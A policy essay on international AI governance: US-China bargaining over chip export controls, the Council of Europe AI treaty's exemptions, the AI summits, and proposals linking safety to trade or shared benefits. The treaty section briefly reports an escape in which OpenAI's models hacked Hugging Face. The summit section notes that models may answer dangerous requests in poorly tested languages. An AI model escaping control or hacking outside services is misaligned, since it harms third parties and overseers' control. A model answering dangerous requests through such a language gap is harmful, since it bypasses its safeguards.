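Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't restrict AI that interprets radar warnings or recommends targets, as long as a person makes the final decision, and it provides no way to verify compliance.

The published accounts of the meeting don't mention anything given in return for the statement. China had shown it was willing to link nuclear issues to other disputes in July 2024, when it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It agreed to the statement even though those sales had not stopped.

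Better evidence is that neither government withdrew the statement on nuclear weapons when their trade dispute escalated in December. On 2 December the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the ban it has now suspended until January. A private understanding on some other subject is still possible, but if Biden had promised relief from chip controls in exchange for the statement, he would have broken that promise in just over two weeks, and Beijing would have had good reason to say so.

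The Lima statement probably didn't need a side payment because it required so little of either government. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. Each government gained a little reassurance from the other's promise and gave up nothing it wanted to do. Limits on training or a duty to test models would be different, because a government that accepted them might fall behind one that didn't. The statement is therefore a good precedent for keeping safety promises separate from trade only when those promises are undemanding.

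### Leverage

The case for bargaining over export controls begins with China wanting something that only the United States and its allies can supply. Beijing has a reason to keep talking if Washington might relax a control or add another, and the talks can then cover AI risk too. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing was trying to head off new tariffs and export controls. In November the economist Alicia García Herrero similarly told reporters that China needed to stop the "spiral" of controls.

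The evidence is stronger for the part about new controls than for the part about selling chips. China suspended its rare earth controls in exchange for relief from the ownership rule. Washington gained much less by agreeing to license the H20, and less than three months later China announced far broader controls on the same metals. The autumn truce didn't fully restore mineral shipments either. In November 2025 the White House called China's new general licences a "de facto removal" of its mineral controls, yet ten months later the two governments were still discussing how to return shipments to "appropriate levels".

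Beijing also kept turning the chips away. Permission to buy them is a weak concession when Beijing would rather Chinese companies bought from Huawei. Analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent by the end of 2026. Huang, who said in April that conceding the market is "a disservice to our country", would blame the export controls. He may be right, but H200 licences would still have been worth less to Beijing by the time Washington offered them.

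There is little sign that chip sales secured anything from China on AI risk. The September dialogue came after the H200 licences, but China's pledge in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI came just after Washington had tightened its export controls. Bessent said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal. If he is right, selling powerful chips to China weakens the American lead that makes the talks possible.

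### Credibility

Opponents argue that a safeguard loses its authority once the government has sold it, because a 25 per cent duty does not make a dangerous chip safer to export, and people will reasonably suspect that danger was never the reason for the restriction. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law and to keep technology executives out of the negotiations.

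The administration can reasonably point out that it has never approved sales of Nvidia's best chips and that it attached conditions to the H200. Biden's rules had also allowed some chips, including the H20. A White House spokesman told Roll Call that Trump had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". A government can allow sales of weaker chips and still be serious about restricting the strongest ones. The November rule also suggests that officials had not given up on the controls, whatever prompted its timing.

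In the United States, the trades seem to have damaged trust in the president's handling of the controls more than support for the controls. Members of both parties responded by trying to write the controls into the defence bill, so that Trump could not relax them as easily. Roll Call reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill on tracking chips by 42 votes to 0. The controls may become firmer because the president treated them as negotiable, although concern about smuggling and hostility to China would have won many of those votes anyway.

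The evidence about allies is weaker. The Dutch government has objected to the bill that would press it to restrict ASML's sales of chipmaking machines. ASML's revenue from China is enough to explain the objection, and the Dutch were reluctant under Biden too, though it is awkward for Washington to ask this of them while taking a cut of Nvidia's sales.

The lesson for Beijing, that threats can get American security rules suspended, may matter more. In October 2025 it threatened the supply of rare earths in response to an American security rule, and Washington suspended the rule. It made another threat after the remote access rule in November 2026, but Washington had not backed down by early December. Trump has until 10 January to decide whether to trade away that rule as well. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress, who take their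 seats a week earlier, to press him to enforce the controls or restore them.

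## The first AI treaty, the AI summits and proposed safety bargains

The United States and China can bargain over AI because each has something the other badly wants. Such exchanges are hard to arrange among dozens of governments, and negotiators of wider AI agreements have mostly won signatures by asking less of the signatories.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on AI, requires governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union, and it lets countries outside Europe join many of its treaties. Serious negotiations on the convention ran from spring 2023 to March 2024, while the EU was finishing its AI Act.

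### Who wanted the exemptions

According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews, the United States and the European Commission dominated the treaty talks. The Americans would accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf. Congress had passed no general law on private AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies, so US negotiators had little legal basis for promising more. Canada, Japan and the UK took the same side. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a note by the law firm Akin, reports that these countries and Israel threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies.

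The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out, while the American side wanted it to cover them only if a government opted in. Either system would have let a government exempt its companies, but under the EU's proposal the government would have had to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell thinks the final wording appealed to Washington because it avoided such an announcement.

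The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, requires every government that joins to "address" the risks of private AI. A government can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warned that this vagueness was a serious weakness because private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

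The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually gave way.

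A logroll like the one that opened the first section would have put both companies and national security under the treaty, because the EU cared more about covering companies and the United States more about covering national security. Neither negotiator had the authority to make that trade. Each side instead won the exemption it wanted by refusing a duty that the other side wanted.

### How the text changed

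| Subject | Draft of January 2023 | Draft of December 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Covered, like public bodies | Three options, from full coverage to "appropriate steps" | Governments must address the risks but choose how |
| National security | Only national defence excluded | Several options, all mentioning international law | Exempt, along with national defence |
| Safety of AI systems | Governments must "ensure" adequate safety and security requirements | Strong and weak wording side by side | Governments take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability |
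| Health and the environment | Governments must preserve both | Duty on health kept, environment in doubt | No duty to preserve either |
| Whistleblowers | No article | Protection proposed, in brackets | No article |

The January text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came from the committee's chair, and governments had not agreed to it. An earlier draft from 2022 would have covered only AI operated by the public sector, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. The Americans could therefore say that they were defending the treaty's original scope. The safety duty is a clearer case of dilution, because a government could meet the adopted version by encouraging companies to follow a voluntary standard.

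Some of the dilution came from small changes in wording. Most of the options on national security that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December made respect for international law a condition, exempting an activity only "if" it complied. The adopted text exempts it "with the understanding that" it does. Most of the options also covered only "essential" security interests, and the final version dropped that word.

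Campaigners did win a requirement for governments to assess AI's effects on human rights and democracy. Governments must also require testing, "where appropriate", before anyone first uses a system and after significant changes to it. The treaty exempts research, except for tests that could interfere with human rights. It might therefore cover an escape like the one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, whereas the EU's AI Act may not. But the treaty has no special rules for frontier models and does not require outside audits. Companies noticed early that it would require little of them, and Hoxtell found that their attendance dropped considerably after the draft of July 2023.

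### What the exemptions bought

The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the five governments that had threatened to stay out. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. Because the EU is not a member, the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three by members.

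The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which already binds them. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The five governments for which negotiators narrowed the text have signed but have taken on no duties.

Many EU governments, including France and Germany, had argued that a modest treaty with many members would do more good than a strict one with few. This is reasonable, and Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* notes that stricter human rights treaties tend to attract fewer ratifications. These governments also gave up little by taking this position, because the AI Act would protect their own citizens whatever the treaty said. Governments can tighten their declarations at any time, and within two years of joining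 they must report what they have done about private companies. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly has urged members to apply the treaty to companies in full, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

So far the bargain has been a poor one. If negotiators had kept companies in the treaty, the five might not have signed, but the list of ratifications would probably look the same. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the earlier example of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its negotiators kept legal duties few so that an American president could join without the Senate, and the next president left. In both cases the concession was permanent, but the membership it was meant to secure depended on later governments. The AI treaty's negotiators could have limited this risk by making the lighter option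 for companies expire after a few years. Britain, Canada or Japan may still ratify, which would make the bargain look better.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain devoted the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to the risks of frontier AI. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (quoted in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). It created no duties, but governments backed a regular scientific report on the risks.

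The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, yet it produced the most specific promises on safety. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Ministers agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris.

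| Summit | Main subjects | Who endorsed the main text | What it offered on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier risk | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A shared warning and joint research |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusion | 27 countries and the EU at ministerial level, without China | Company limits, and a plan for common thresholds |
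| Paris, February 2025 | Public benefit, jobs, investment, sustainability | 61 countries, including China and India, without the US and UK | A general pledge that AI should be safe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access, investment | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary cooperation |

Governments did not agree on thresholds in Paris. Their statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, and also covered monopolies and sustainability. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security or explain how global governance would work. The summit's biggest announcements were about funding, including an EU plan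 to raise €200 billion for AI.

India focused its summit on development and access. Its officials counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, and several leading developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. The United States endorsed the declaration, though the head of its delegation said "we totally reject global governance of AI".

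Defenders of the wider agenda say it brought in countries that a meeting on safety alone would have left out. The number of signatures roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, which supports their claim. Poorer countries have had little say in AI governance, and many of them reasonably care more about whether they can afford AI and whether it works in their languages than about a model that nobody in the country could build. Testing in more languages also makes models safer, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer hardly tested.

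The Bletchley summit attracted China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria with an agenda confined to frontier risk. The hosts of later summits added other subjects, which competed with the safety promises for ministers' time, and the countries that joined later endorsed texts with almost no commitments on frontier risk. The wider agenda was not issue linkage, since no country had to accept a safety duty to receive investment or access.

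Other changes probably mattered as much. A new American administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and it would have resisted common thresholds whatever the agenda. The companies' promises from Seoul lasted better than the ministers' because California, New York and the EU have since required companies by law to prepare or publish safety plans.

### Market access for certified countries

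Some researchers have proposed linking AI safety rules to trade, which the summits did not do. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international body should certify countries, rather than individual developers, for regulating their AI companies to an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. International aviation works similarly. If a country's regulator oversees its airlines badly, the United States may stop them from adding flights there.

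Uncertified countries would lose exports, and members would pay more for some imports. Suppose a country has ten export markets, each worth 1, and meeting the safety standard would cost 6. If three of the markets belong to the scheme, staying out costs 3, so the country stays out. Once seven belong, staying out costs 7, so it joins. The first members therefore give up trade before the scheme is large enough to persuade others to join.

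The scheme would put the least pressure on the countries that matter most. The United States and China have most of the leading developers and very large home markets, so either could stay out more easily than Kenya. China and India used the same advantage against the trade ban in the ozone treaty. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a firm had used an uncertified model to design a car part. If a developer used a dangerous model only in-house, it would export nothing for them to stop.

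If the United States or China did join, other countries would face strong pressure to join too. Market access would then help spread a standard the leading powers had already accepted. Spreading it would still be useful as more countries become able to train frontier models.

### Shared benefits for accepting safeguards

Other proposals offer members something new instead of threatening their existing trade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes two of them. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) would have members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from non-members. "NPT+", by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), adapts the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would allow advanced AI to spread to a limited extent under rules on its use, and would share the benefits. It might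 also need less intrusive monitoring.

A simpler version would give a country computing power in return for admitting inspectors. Taxpayers and AI companies in the leading countries would pay for the shared benefits, while the recipients would give up some secrecy and control over their own projects.

The added risk depends on what governments share. Money, or medicines that AI helped to discover, would add little danger. Remote access to a model in the supplier's data centre could allow misuse, but the supplier can monitor users and cut them off. Chips are hard to recover after delivery, and a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are easy to copy and impossible to recall. Hatz notes that released weights have no close equivalent in the nuclear field, where civilian assistance has already had both benefits and drawbacks.

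Helping a rival catch up could also be dangerous. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Sharing safety techniques can also be risky. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China found that complex safety technology is hard to share without trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

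The safest benefits to share are therefore those that suppliers can withdraw and that don't help the recipient build a frontier model. These should appeal to most countries, but much less to any that want to train their own frontier models. Inspectors would most need to see the data centres in those countries.

### Restrictions on countries outside

Several of these plans would also withhold chips from non-members. This would hurt non-members most, but Nvidia and the companies that make chipmaking machines would also lose customers. Members would have to agree on what to restrict and keep the list current. Hatz's review also reports doubts about relying on hardware, because a country can use a model's released weights without the chips needed to train it.

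Countries outside the arrangement may also see it as an attempt to keep them behind. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that Moscow saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding on AI, so a club led by one of them would probably drive the other to build a rival club.

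### Lessons from security agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five arrangements for controlling weapons and sensitive technology and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on governments to report on themselves. The Soviet Union, a member, secretly ran a weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, and the West learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989.

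Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, which cannot refuse. The convention has 193 members, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, has 187. So strict verification need not keep countries from joining a treaty, at least when few of them want the weapon. This may not carry over to AI, because many more governments want powerful AI than want chemical weapons.

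Wasil and colleagues also recommend sharing benefits, since the chemical and nuclear agencies both help members with peaceful uses of the technology. Their cases don't show how much this help led countries to join, because countries that joined for other reasons would receive it too. The study also covers only agreements that governments reached, and as with Poast's alliances, failed talks might be better evidence of whether an offer works.

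The evidence on enforcement is discouraging. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia also held up changes to the lists of controlled goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate export controls by consensus. A consensus rule would be a serious handicap for an AI agreement, because a compute threshold can go out of date in a year or two.

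A government can link a treaty to another dispute after signing it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, including its inspections, and gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other as before, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt a treaty on AI inspections between Washington and Beijing in the same way, even if its text never mentioned trade or territory.

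### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. Although neither can impose duties, the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. A campaign launched in September 2025 asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, and with a few weeks left they have not.

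China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered to host it in Shanghai. Chinese officials stressed cooperation with developing countries and wider access to AI. They did not make access conditional on inspections, so the proposal resembles the New Delhi agenda more than the nuclear bargain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that November. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and put large collections of chips under monitoring. AI companies and chipmakers would lose much of their business, and governments would get little in return except protection from the danger. That would be enough if they shared the institute's view of the risk, but few do. No government appears to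 have formally offered computing power in exchange for inspections.
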